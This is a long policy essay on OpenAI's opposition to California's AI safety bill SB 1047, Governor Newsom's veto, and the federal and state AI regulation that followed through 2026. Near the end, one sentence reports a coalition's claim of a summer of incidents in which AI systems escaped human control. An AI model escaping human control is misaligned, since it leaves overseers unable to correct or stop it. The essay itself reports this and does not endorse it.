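The former employees thought OpenAI's opposition to rules it claimed to follow already raised "questions about the strength of those commitments". It does, but a company can intend to keep a promise and still not want a prosecutor to interpret it. Anthropic wrote in July that it found many ambiguities in its own safety policy when it first applied it to a product launch, although its leaders had spent months drafting it. A developer in that position had an honest reason to fear state enforcement of the details. By 21 August, however, the bill left most of the details to the developer.

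### OpenAI's reply, and the charge of inconsistency

Saunders and Kokotajlo ended with their most personal criticism. They wrote that Altman, "our former boss, has repeatedly called for AI regulation" but opposed it now that it was "on the table". They quoted the 2015 email about supporting "all regulation" and cited his 2023 Senate testimony.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider that the company strongly disagreed with "the mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047" and referred its reporter to Kwon's letter, according to Business Insider's *Former OpenAI researchers warn of 'catastrophic harm'* (2024). The statement did not specify the alleged mischaracterization. Kwon had begun by declaring the company's support for federal rules, so OpenAI was most likely objecting to being described as an opponent of regulation in general. But Saunders and Kokotajlo had not concealed that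 position, since two of their four replies to Kwon were about Congress and federal policy.

On a literal reading, OpenAI has a good defence, because Altman had asked Congress for a licensing agency and proposed an international authority for more powerful systems, but had never asked for a state law. Someone can want the federal government to license pilots and still object to fifty different state licences. The 2015 email does little to weaken this defence.

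But it does not explain why OpenAI preferred no law to a state law while Congress did nothing. Saunders and Kokotajlo pointed out that if Congress acted, it "can preempt CA legislation", and the bill's own text gave precedence to federal law. A company that wanted binding federal rules could have accepted SB 1047 as a stopgap while lobbying for a federal law to replace it. Its lobbying might have had more success, because businesses facing a state law have more reason to press Congress for a national one.

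OpenAI could have answered that Congress's power to preempt state laws matters little if Congress never uses it, and Saunders and Kokotajlo themselves expected Congress not to act. In that case California's rules would have stayed, other states might have added their own, and supporters of those laws would have fought any attempt to displace them. This worry about a patchwork of state laws is reasonable, but it covers only the drawbacks of having a state law. Anyone who believes regulation is "essential", as Altman called it in 2023, must also consider the drawbacks of going without it, which Kwon did not discuss.

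OpenAI's requests had also changed. Kwon did not ask Congress to enact the tests and audits in SB 1047 or repeat Altman's call for licences, as he could have done if the level of government had been the only problem. OpenAI may still have favoured strict federal rules and left them out because the letter was about another subject. But together with Altman's silence on licensing that July, the omission suggests that the company had become less interested in binding rules from anyone.

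Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's opposition was "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022", in which the industry would study the long-term risks, make voluntary commitments about dangerous thresholds, and then use those commitments as a template for legislation. This is one former employee's memory of the plan, but it fits the White House commitments, which the companies intended to last until regulations on much the same issues came into force. OpenAI did not flatly contradict itself, but it had asked for binding rules when none were close to passing and then opposed a milder set without proposing any others.

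### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic, another San Francisco developer of frontier models, told the Assembly's appropriations committee on 23 July that it did not support SB 1047 as it stood but would if the legislature made a list of changes. Its central proposal was to stop the state from enforcing safety standards before any harm had occurred, and instead to hold companies liable if a poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe.

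Anthropic justified that liability by contrasting AI with a laptop. It argued that a court would rightly not blame a laptop's maker if a terrorist used one to plan an attack, because the maker could not realistically have prevented it. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help, so in Anthropic's view the developer has a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps to prevent them.

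In August, Wiener accepted many of Anthropic's requests, including eliminating the Frontier Model Division and having courts weigh the quality of a developer's protocol. He kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days, the checks on customers of large computing clusters, and the open-ended fourth kind of critical harm. He also kept the broad whistleblower protections, which Anthropic had asked him to limit to direct employees who reported false statements about a safety plan or failures to follow it. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that they disagreed with some of Anthropic's requests, probably including this one.

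On 21 August, the same day as Kwon's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom. He thought the bill was now "halfway between" the original and Anthropic's version and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said the company was not certain (Anthropic (2024)). He liked the requirement to adopt a safety plan and be honest about it, and the link between the plan's quality and liability. He still worried that the rules for auditors were ambiguous and that the Attorney General could seek court orders before any harm occurred. He blamed much of the opposition on the bill's supporters, saying they had paid too little attention to collateral damage until very late.

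Amodei briefly addressed Kwon's main argument. He wrote that catastrophic risks "might be best handled at the federal level" in theory, but he feared that Congress would not act in time because serious misuse could be possible in as little as one to three years. California could still draw on federal expertise by using the US AI Safety Institute's guidance.

Saunders and Kokotajlo held up Anthropic's conduct as the way OpenAI should have behaved. They slightly overstated Anthropic's support, quoting it as saying that the bill "presents a feasible compliance burden" when Amodei had written "likely presents" and never formally endorsed the bill. The two companies' conduct may also have differed less than it appeared, because OpenAI had been talking to Wiener's office for months and could have suggested changes in private. Anthropic also had its own interests, since it marketed itself on safety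 and several of its requests would have made the bill easier on companies like itself.

Even so, Anthropic's letter is the best evidence against OpenAI's defence. Anthropic was a direct competitor, subject to the same duties, and also preferred federal rules, yet it concluded that a state law was probably worth having. That preference therefore cannot by itself explain why OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic made a similar choice in 2025, when it endorsed SB 53, saying that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". By then it also described SB 1047 as plagued by prescriptive technical mandates, a harsher judgement than Amodei's.

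### The September statement

On 9 September, after both houses had passed the bill, a larger group of insiders backed it in a public statement. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) counted around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the signatories, while Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* put the number at 113. The signatories wrote that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to obtain biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and guard against them.

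The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike, Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah, Saunders and Kokotajlo. Thirty-seven signatories worked at companies that opposed the bill, 19 of them at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Others took less of a risk, including Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal, who signed two weeks after the company's owner, Elon Musk, said that California should probably pass the bill.

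The fifteen signers were a small fraction of OpenAI's staff and not a random sample, so their number does not show what most employees thought. Others may have agreed but kept quiet because the company had recently threatened departing employees' equity. The signers' views are stronger evidence on whether companies could carry out the bill's duties, because many of them had built or tested the models in question. They did not address Kwon's argument that the federal government, rather than California, should impose such duties.

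## The final votes and the governor's veto

Kwon's letter reached Assembly members a week before they voted, but they still passed the bill. The only change to the text after the letter, a 22 August amendment on who could sit on the Board of Frontier Models, did not resolve his objection to the Board itself.

### The votes of 28 and 29 August

The California State Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to its official record, the *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). Seven Democrats and nine Republicans voted no, and two Republicans voted yes. The Democrats who opposed it included Evan Low, whose district was in Silicon Valley, and Jacqui Irwin, who wrote another AI bill that Newsom signed that September. Matt Haney and Phil Ting, who represented San Francisco, OpenAI's home city, both voted for it.

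FastDemocracy, a legislative tracker, lists another 15 members as not voting. Two were absent because of illness, but the other 13 had answered the roll call that morning. A bill needs 41 votes in the 80-seat Assembly regardless of how many members vote, so not voting has much the same effect as voting no.

The Senate then approved the Assembly's amendments on 29 August by 30 votes to 9, according to the bill history on BillSponsor. It had passed the earlier version in May by 32 to 1, so opposition grew over the summer even as Wiener softened the bill. Kwon's letter probably contributed little to this, because the campaign against the bill was already months old when he sent it and he copied in only one other senator.

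Wiener's office published slightly different totals on the day of each vote. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* gives 49 to 15 for the Assembly, and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* gives 29 to 9 for the Senate. Both Assembly totals add up to 64, so they differ only in whether one member is counted as a yes or a no. Members can ask to change their votes after a roll call, but the journal records no such changes on SB 1047, though it records several on other bills that day. Wiener's office probably used an unofficial count. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives 41 to 9 for the Assembly, which appears to be a count taken when the bill reached the number of votes it needed. In the Senate, one member probably voted after Wiener's office had taken its figure. These explanations are guesses, but none of the differences affected the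 result.

### The governor's three weeks

The legislature sent the bill to Newsom on 9 September, and he had until the end of the month to sign or veto it. More than 125 actors, directors and other entertainers asked him to sign. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that over 4,000 supporters called his office. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that a YouGov poll found nearly 80 percent of voters nationally in favour. However, answers about a bill few people have read depend heavily on how the pollster describes it.

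The bill's opponents had better access to Newsom. According to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), they included Meta, OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan and Ron Conway, and hired prominent lobbying firms, some run by people with ties to Newsom. Conway had supported both Newsom and Wiener.

Newsom hinted at his doubts at a technology conference in San Francisco, where he said he wanted rules that supported "risk-taking, but not recklessness", and that the bill had "created its own weather system". In an interview quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he called it the rare kind of bill where "it depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. He may have been joking, but the remark is a reason not to assume that his formal explanation was complete.

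### The veto message and the letter

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His veto message does not mention OpenAI, but it covers many of the same topics as Kwon's letter.

| Issue | Kwon's letter | Newsom's message |
|---|---|---|
| The bill's aim | Supported safe development of frontier models | Agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting |
| National security risks | A matter for federal agencies | California has a role too |
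| Acting before Congress | Federal work was already under way | A California-only approach "may well be warranted" |
| Federal expertise | State agencies would compete for scarce experts | The US AI Safety Institute's work could inform policy |
| A patchwork of state laws | A reason to keep regulation federal | Not mentioned |
| Innovation | The bill would slow it and drive people away | The bill might curtail it, but no prediction that anyone would leave |
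| Narrower state laws | Welcome on deepfakes and bias in hiring | He had signed over a dozen in 30 days |
| Thresholds of size and cost | Not mentioned | His main objection |

Newsom and Kwon agreed most on innovation and narrower laws. Both feared that the bill would hold back a technology they expected to do a great deal of good, and both liked laws aimed at specific, known problems, including deepfakes. But unlike Kwon, Newsom did not think states should limit themselves to such laws. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that the consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable.

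Newsom rejected Kwon's central argument, writing that he disagreed with anyone who thought California had no role "in regulating potential national security implications of this technology". He was probably answering OpenAI, since Kwon had opened his case with national security. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), sent the day after Kwon's letter, also argued for leaving the matter to federal efforts but did not mention national security. Newsom may still have heard the argument from others in private.

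Newsom also rejected the idea that California should wait for Congress. Like Wiener, he thought a state law might be especially justified if Congress did not act, but he said it must rest on "empirical evidence and science". As examples of such work, he cited the US AI Safety Institute's developing guidance on national security risks and the studies he had ordered from state agencies in September 2023 on how AI might threaten California's critical infrastructure.

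This condition is a weaker objection to SB 1047 than it first appears, because the bill already relied on the institute's guidance. Newsom could reasonably have replied that the state should wait for the institute to finish its work before legislating. He did not say how much evidence would be enough, or how the state should gather evidence about catastrophes before one happened.

### Size against use

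Newsom's main objection was that the bill selected models by the cost and amount of computing used to train them. He argued that this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

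The bill's omission of small models is a weakness. A model trained only on biological data can cost far less than $100 million and still be useful to someone designing a pathogen. That is a reason to add some small models to the law, but it is hard to see how having no rules for the large ones would have made the public safer.

How much a model's use matters depends on the type of harm. If the worry is discrimination, it matters a great deal whether the model is making hiring decisions or drafting party invitations. Use matters much less for weapons, because a general-purpose model that drafts invitations may also be able to explain how to make a nerve agent, and a rule that covered only high-risk settings might miss it. The bill's main duties also applied to the model as a whole, so a developer would not have had to run new safety tests for each trivial use.

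Kwon had not complained about the thresholds. But OpenAI had made a similar argument to European officials in 2022, as IBM had at the 2023 Senate hearing, and several of the bill's academic critics agreed. Newsom could have gotten the idea from many people.

Newsom's two complaints also conflict, as Wiener quickly pointed out. A law covering small but dangerous models would apply to the start-ups and academic developers that the thresholds were meant to spare. Yet VentureBeat's *California AI bill veto could allow smaller devs models to flourish* found industry figures who welcomed the veto because they thought it would protect small developers.

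### Reactions

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of powerful companies, which still faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". He summed up Newsom's criticisms as "that the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far", and called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". This last claim was too strong, because leading researchers had helped write the bill but others of similar standing opposed it, and they disagreed partly because there was little direct evidence about catastrophic risks.

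Wiener also wrote that he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to change the bill. If Newsom's office did keep its objection to itself until the veto, it missed a chance to have the thresholds rewritten. Wiener did approve of Newsom's agreement that California had a part to play in reducing the risks.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who had supported the bill, went through the veto message line by line in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He observed that most of the safeguards the bill required amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. His summary leaves out the audits and the shutdown duty, but it shows how close the bill was to the "safety protocols" that Newsom said he wanted.

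Opponents of the bill welcomed the veto. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called it "sensible", and Andreessen praised Newsom for siding with economic growth and "freedom to compute". The California Chamber of Commerce thanked him and said the bill would have put the state's position as a centre of innovation at tremendous risk.

OpenAI seems to have made no public statement about the veto. When the bill passed in August, the company declined to comment and pointed reporters to Kwon's letter, according to the news story *California SB 1047 AI safety bill passed state assembly*.

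The legislature could have overridden the veto with two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, the Senate threshold that the California State Senate's *Senate Supplemental File* (2024) lists for other vetoed bills. The bill had won 30 votes in the Senate but was six short of two-thirds in the Assembly. Overrides are rare in California, and the legislature let this veto stand.

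### What the letter changed

Critics of the veto attributed it to tech companies' influence. Transformer published a piece titled *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, and Consumer Watchdog's *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It* accuses him of listening to "the Metas, Googles, and OpenAIs of the world". OpenAI got the outcome it wanted, but that doesn't show that its letter helped produce it.

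OpenAI's letter came late in the campaign against the bill. As The Markup reported on 12 August, more than 130 start-up founders had already signed a letter with Y Combinator warning that the bill could "kill California tech", and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and prominent AI researcher, had come out against it. On 15 August, eight members of Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also asked him for a veto, citing Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna in support, but not OpenAI. Kwon copied his letter to Newsom and mentioned the eight members' request, but did not ask for a veto himself. Brice nevertheless reported that OpenAI had urged Newsom not to sign.

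Newsom's reasons also have little in common with Kwon's. He publicly rejected the letter's main argument and based the veto on an objection it did not contain, which he would have had no obvious reason to do if the letter had persuaded him. His call for more evidence about a technology "still in its infancy" is closer to Lofgren's complaint that the science of AI safety was immature, which Kwon had left out. On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced a group of experts, with Li among its leaders, to help design new safeguards. Judging by this evidence, Lofgren and Li influenced his reasoning more than OpenAI did.

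The members of Congress were probably also harder for Newsom to ignore. They were fellow Democrats, and one of them, former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, represented San Francisco, where Newsom had been mayor. Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) describes their intervention in a state bill as unusual. Opposition from a company that the bill would regulate would not have been surprising.

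Newsom's veto message may not have given all his reasons, since a politician may leave out one that would look bad. He could have wanted to please the technology industry and chosen an objection that sounded better. In that case, OpenAI's opposition could have mattered more than its arguments. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, and Anthropic was unwilling to endorse it outright, so Newsom could veto it without going against any major developer except Musk's xAI. If OpenAI had backed the bill, opponents would have found it much harder to claim that the bill would cripple the industry.

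Lobbying records cannot show whether OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 influenced Newsom's veto. California requires companies that lobby state officials to report which bills they lobbied on and how much they spent in total, but not what they said or how much they spent on each bill. There seems to be no public record of whether OpenAI's executives or lobbyists spoke to Newsom about the bill. No one outside his office can know whether he would have signed it if OpenAI had stayed silent or supported it.

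## What became of the federal rules the letter relied on

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the federal measures Kwon had cited against it were most of what remained. He had cited an executive order, a testing institute and three bills. President Trump revoked the order, the bills expired, and the institute still exists under another name. By December 2026 Congress had passed no law requiring developers to test their most powerful models or withhold dangerous ones.

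### The executive order

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 was the only measure on Kwon's list that required anything of frontier developers. He issued it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model from theft and share their safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data the threshold was 10^23 operations, so the order covered some of the small, specialised models that Newsom criticised SB 1047 for leaving out.

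The order only imposed reporting duties, so a company whose tests gave alarming results could still release the model without publishing those results. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalized it.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and five months after Kwon's letter. OpenAI could have foreseen this, since the Republican platform had promised in July 2024 to repeal the order and the presidential race was close when Kwon wrote.

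### The institute and OpenAI's testing agreement

The US AI Safety Institute could not compel companies to do anything. On 29 August 2024, eight days after Kwon's letter and on the day of the California Senate's final vote, it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give it access to major new models before and after release, and work with it on ways to test models and reduce their risks. Altman wrote on social media that it was important for this to happen at the national level.

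The agreement gave Kwon's argument some support, since a federal body would now examine OpenAI's models with expertise that California lacked. The institute and its British counterpart tested o1, an OpenAI model, before its full release that December. But the agreement was voluntary, and its published terms gave the institute no say over whether OpenAI released a model. Senator Warren's office had asked OpenAI about this three weeks before the agreement.

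In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it to focus on security risks and assess foreign models. It kept working with OpenAI. That year its staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer, and OpenAI fixed them within a business day.

At the start of June 2026, Trump signed an order on advanced AI that, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), put the National Security Agency rather than CAISI in charge of evaluating the risks of frontier models. OpenAI wanted CAISI's civilian scientists to do the job, although Altman supported the order in public. In 2024 Kwon had listed the defence and intelligence agencies among the bodies best placed to manage these risks, so the order was a version of what he had described.

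### The three bills

None of the three bills would have placed a safety duty on developers, as Kwon's descriptions had suggested. The Future of AI Innovation Act would have given the institute a basis in law and had it develop voluntary standards. The CREATE AI Act would have made permanent the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. The NSF AI Education Act would have had the National Science Foundation fund scholarships and training.

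The Senate Commerce Committee had approved the Future of AI Innovation Act three weeks before Kwon wrote. None of the three bills became law before that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, so they lapsed. Members of the House reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in March 2025. In June 2026, OpenAI was still asking Congress to give the institute permanent legal status and funding, which was the main purpose of the bill it had endorsed two years before.

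### The push to stop states from acting

OpenAI's next major statement on federal policy asked for less regulation than Kwon's letter had implied. On 13 March 2025, in response to a White House call for ideas for a national AI plan, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would share access and knowledge with the federal government in return for relief from state AI laws. It counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year and argued that burdensome state laws would help China.

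This is the hardest of OpenAI's statements since the letter to reconcile with its claim that it objected only to the level of government, because developers would not have had to join the partnership. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that he wanted one light-touch federal framework. According to the *Washington Post*, he also said that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead. Two years earlier he had proposed licences to another Senate committee.

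Republicans in Congress then tried to block state laws without putting federal ones in their place. On 22 May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ban would have blocked many of the laws on hiring bias that Kwon had been content to leave to the states. Senators turned it into a condition on federal broadband money, and two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, negotiated a shorter version. Blackburn, whose home state of Tennessee protects singers against AI imitations of their voices, then abandoned the compromise. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

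After a similar proposal failed to get into the annual defence bill that autumn, Trump acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". Its aim, as quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), was a "minimally burdensome national standard—not 50 discordant State ones", which is close to Kwon's complaint about a patchwork. But a president cannot cancel state laws by order, and *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a briefing by the law firm Baker Botts, confirms that this order did not itself preempt any.

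Instead, Trump told federal agencies to put pressure on the states. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* lists the main instructions:

- the Attorney General would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court;
- the Commerce Secretary would publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days;
- departments would consider withholding discretionary grants from states with AI laws unless those states signed binding agreements.

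Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on 9 January 2026 and said in her memo that the Justice Department would consult White House advisers about which state laws to challenge. The other agencies were slower. The Washington Legal Foundation, which favours limited regulation, wrote in June that the Commerce Department had still not published its list, three months after the deadline.

The first court action came on 9 April, when Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April, objecting that the law made an exception for algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. This was the department's first intervention in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), but the department did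 not answer when asked whether the intervention was part of the work under Trump's order. It is reasonable to infer that it was, since Colorado's was the only state law the order singled out.

Colorado had repealed its AI law by July, but a new federal proposal against state AI laws still targeted it, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). In August the Justice Department filed a statement supporting another xAI lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The suit challenges Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of real people.

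The two cases concerned discrimination and deepfakes, on which Kwon had said states could make their own policies, and neither involved a frontier safety law. Congress also addressed deepfakes in the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The federal government was therefore active on the subjects Kwon had left to the states, but Congress passed no law on frontier safety, which he had wanted regulated federally.

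Federal pressure on states had a limited effect. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported for the Associated Press in June that Congress had stalled while states were increasingly passing AI laws, though narrower ones than before. According to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026), 29 states had enacted AI legislation by midyear. Its analysis suggested that federal pressure might have led fewer states to legislate without greatly reducing the number of laws.

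### Money from OpenAI and its leaders

OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Companies do not have to break these totals down by subject, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much it spent on state preemption.

Much larger sums went to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend without limit on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It campaigns for a single national AI framework, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote that state's frontier safety law. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) describes Brockman as the group's biggest donor and reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's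 head of global affairs, is considered a force behind these efforts.

OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign. It said that Brockman and his wife Anna had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI neither directed the group nor had any insight into its operations. The statement did not mention Lehane. On this evidence, OpenAI's president, but not the company, paid for a campaign against state laws that the company was publicly coming to accept. Lawmakers could understandably find it hard to separate his position from the company's.

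### OpenAI's proposals of 2026

OpenAI began asking for binding federal rules again in 2026. In April it published a set of policy ideas that critics called a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Nathan Calvin, by then at Encode, told *Fortune* that the document was a real improvement on earlier ones and had good ideas about audits and incident reports.

The detailed proposal came on 2 June in OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI asked Congress to build on the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, an approach it called "reverse federalism". Developers would have to:

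- evaluate their models for severe risks, including CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and put safeguards in place;
- publish their safety frameworks, with redactions;
- hire an independent auditor every year;
- report critical safety incidents;
- protect unreleased model weights from theft;
- refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers.

Companies that broke the rules would face "enforceable consequences", and the law would not give them a blanket exemption from liability for severe harm. This covers most of what SB 1047 would have required, except for the full shutdown capability and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

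The blueprint also went beyond SB 1047 by requiring the most capable models to undergo a federal evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend safeguards, but its role was "not to approve or block deployments". If the agency missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, pointed out that it was unclear what should happen if an evaluation suggested that a model was too dangerous to deploy. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer would decide, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

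OpenAI also asked Congress to preempt state laws on the same risks once the federal framework was in place. This request is more defensible than the one from March 2025, because states would lose their powers only in return for binding federal rules. The first draft bill of the summer was similar. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, two House members, a Republican and a Democrat, proposed that large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks and that states lose the power to regulate AI model development for three years.

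Lehane called that work a productive step. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), he wrote that a federal framework "remains essential" and that states should not have to manage significant national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. This was nearly the same argument Kwon had made about federal expertise, although OpenAI had since accepted state laws.

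His tone was more urgent by 9 September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and said that Congress should act before it adjourned. He wrote that AI was speeding up AI research and that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. He did not repeat the request for preemption, though he referred readers to the blueprint that contained it. He said OpenAI would support serious proposals even if it would have designed them differently.

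A week later, Lehane supported the mandatory outside audits in the FRONTIER Act, a bill with sponsors from both parties, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. CBS called this the first time OpenAI had supported a federal mandate of that kind. It may have been the first time the company had done so for a particular bill, but Altman had asked the Senate for independent audits in 2023.

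### Congress in the autumn of 2026

When Lehane made his appeal, Congress was producing many bills but passing few. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, described three Senate proposals, none with a timetable for a vote. One came from Kennedy, who had questioned Altman at the 2023 hearing. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that OpenAI remained the most supportive of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, but that members still disagreed on what to do.

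One dispute was whether federal rules should preempt state laws. On 16 September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding federal standards that states could exceed. Two of SB 1047's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode, signed the letter. OpenAI's blueprint, by contrast, proposed a single national standard.

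The strongest bills came around the start of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, each of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None is law. The table lists them alongside OpenAI's blueprint.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Can the government stop a release? | Stronger state laws |
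|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | Yes, if the model is dangerous | Stay in force |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Yes, every advanced model needs approval | Stay in force |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes, and models must meet federal safety standards | Stay in force |
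| OpenAI's June blueprint | CAISI, and independent assessors certified by it | No | Displaced on frontier safety |

The MONITOR Act is close to the licensing scheme that Altman requested in May 2023. The SAFE AI Act goes further. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let CAISI require limits on how fast capabilities grow, similar to the cap Altman and his co-founders had suggested that same month. Most of its provisions would take effect after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues thought far too slow, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

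OpenAI does not seem to have taken a public position on the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act by 4 December, or on the revised FRONTIER Act. The closest thing to one is *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published with the company on 30 November. One of its two principles is that there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and the other is that passing each new capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (quoted in Downes, 2026). Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, thought this amounted to no limits at all. That seems too harsh, because a licensing law could be built on the second principle. But so could a voluntary industry standard, and Lehane had said in September that OpenAI would work on one with or without government support.

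All three bills conflict with the blueprint on its two most contentious points, the power to block a release and the preemption of state laws. If OpenAI supports one of them anyway, it will have kept Lehane's promise not to hold out for a perfect bill. Opposing them all for lack of preemption would return the company to its position of August 2024, when it favoured federal rules but opposed the ones on offer.

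### Kwon's premise and Wiener's doubt

Kwon did not say when federal rules would come, so no missed deadline proves him wrong, but Congress has passed no frontier safety law in the two years and three months since his letter. Wiener was right on the narrow question of whether Congress would act soon enough to make a state law unnecessary. SB 1047's main duties would have been in force throughout 2026.

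Wiener's reasoning was less impressive than his conclusion. He pointed to Congress's failure on privacy, but he could not have known that a new president would revoke the executive order or that Republicans would spend 2025 trying to block state laws. OpenAI's own 2025 request for a voluntary partnership did not bring binding rules any closer.

Kwon had also implied that a state law might disrupt federal work. In 2026, however, OpenAI and members of Congress drew on state laws when they drafted federal proposals, which suggests that the state laws helped. This fits the former employees' view that California could legislate first and let Congress replace its law later. But the proposals also followed a jump in AI capabilities and, according to the September coalition, a summer of incidents in which AI systems escaped human control, so Congress might have taken up the subject in 2026 even if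 no state had.

Kwon's best defence is that federal oversight did arrive, through the executive branch. Hashim and colleagues described the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as in effect formalising what the Trump administration was already doing. They also reported that a White House task force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Some of the agencies Kwon named are thus supervising OpenAI more closely than California proposed to. But this supervision, like Biden's order, rests on presidential authority, and the next president could end it as quickly as Trump ended that order.

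The three bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. The three that Kwon cited lapsed in the same way two years earlier. The sponsors of the current bills will have better prospects in the next Congress, which Democrats will control after the November elections. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to clients, predicts more congressional oversight and warns companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. Any bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

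## California's 2025 law and OpenAI's later stance on state rules

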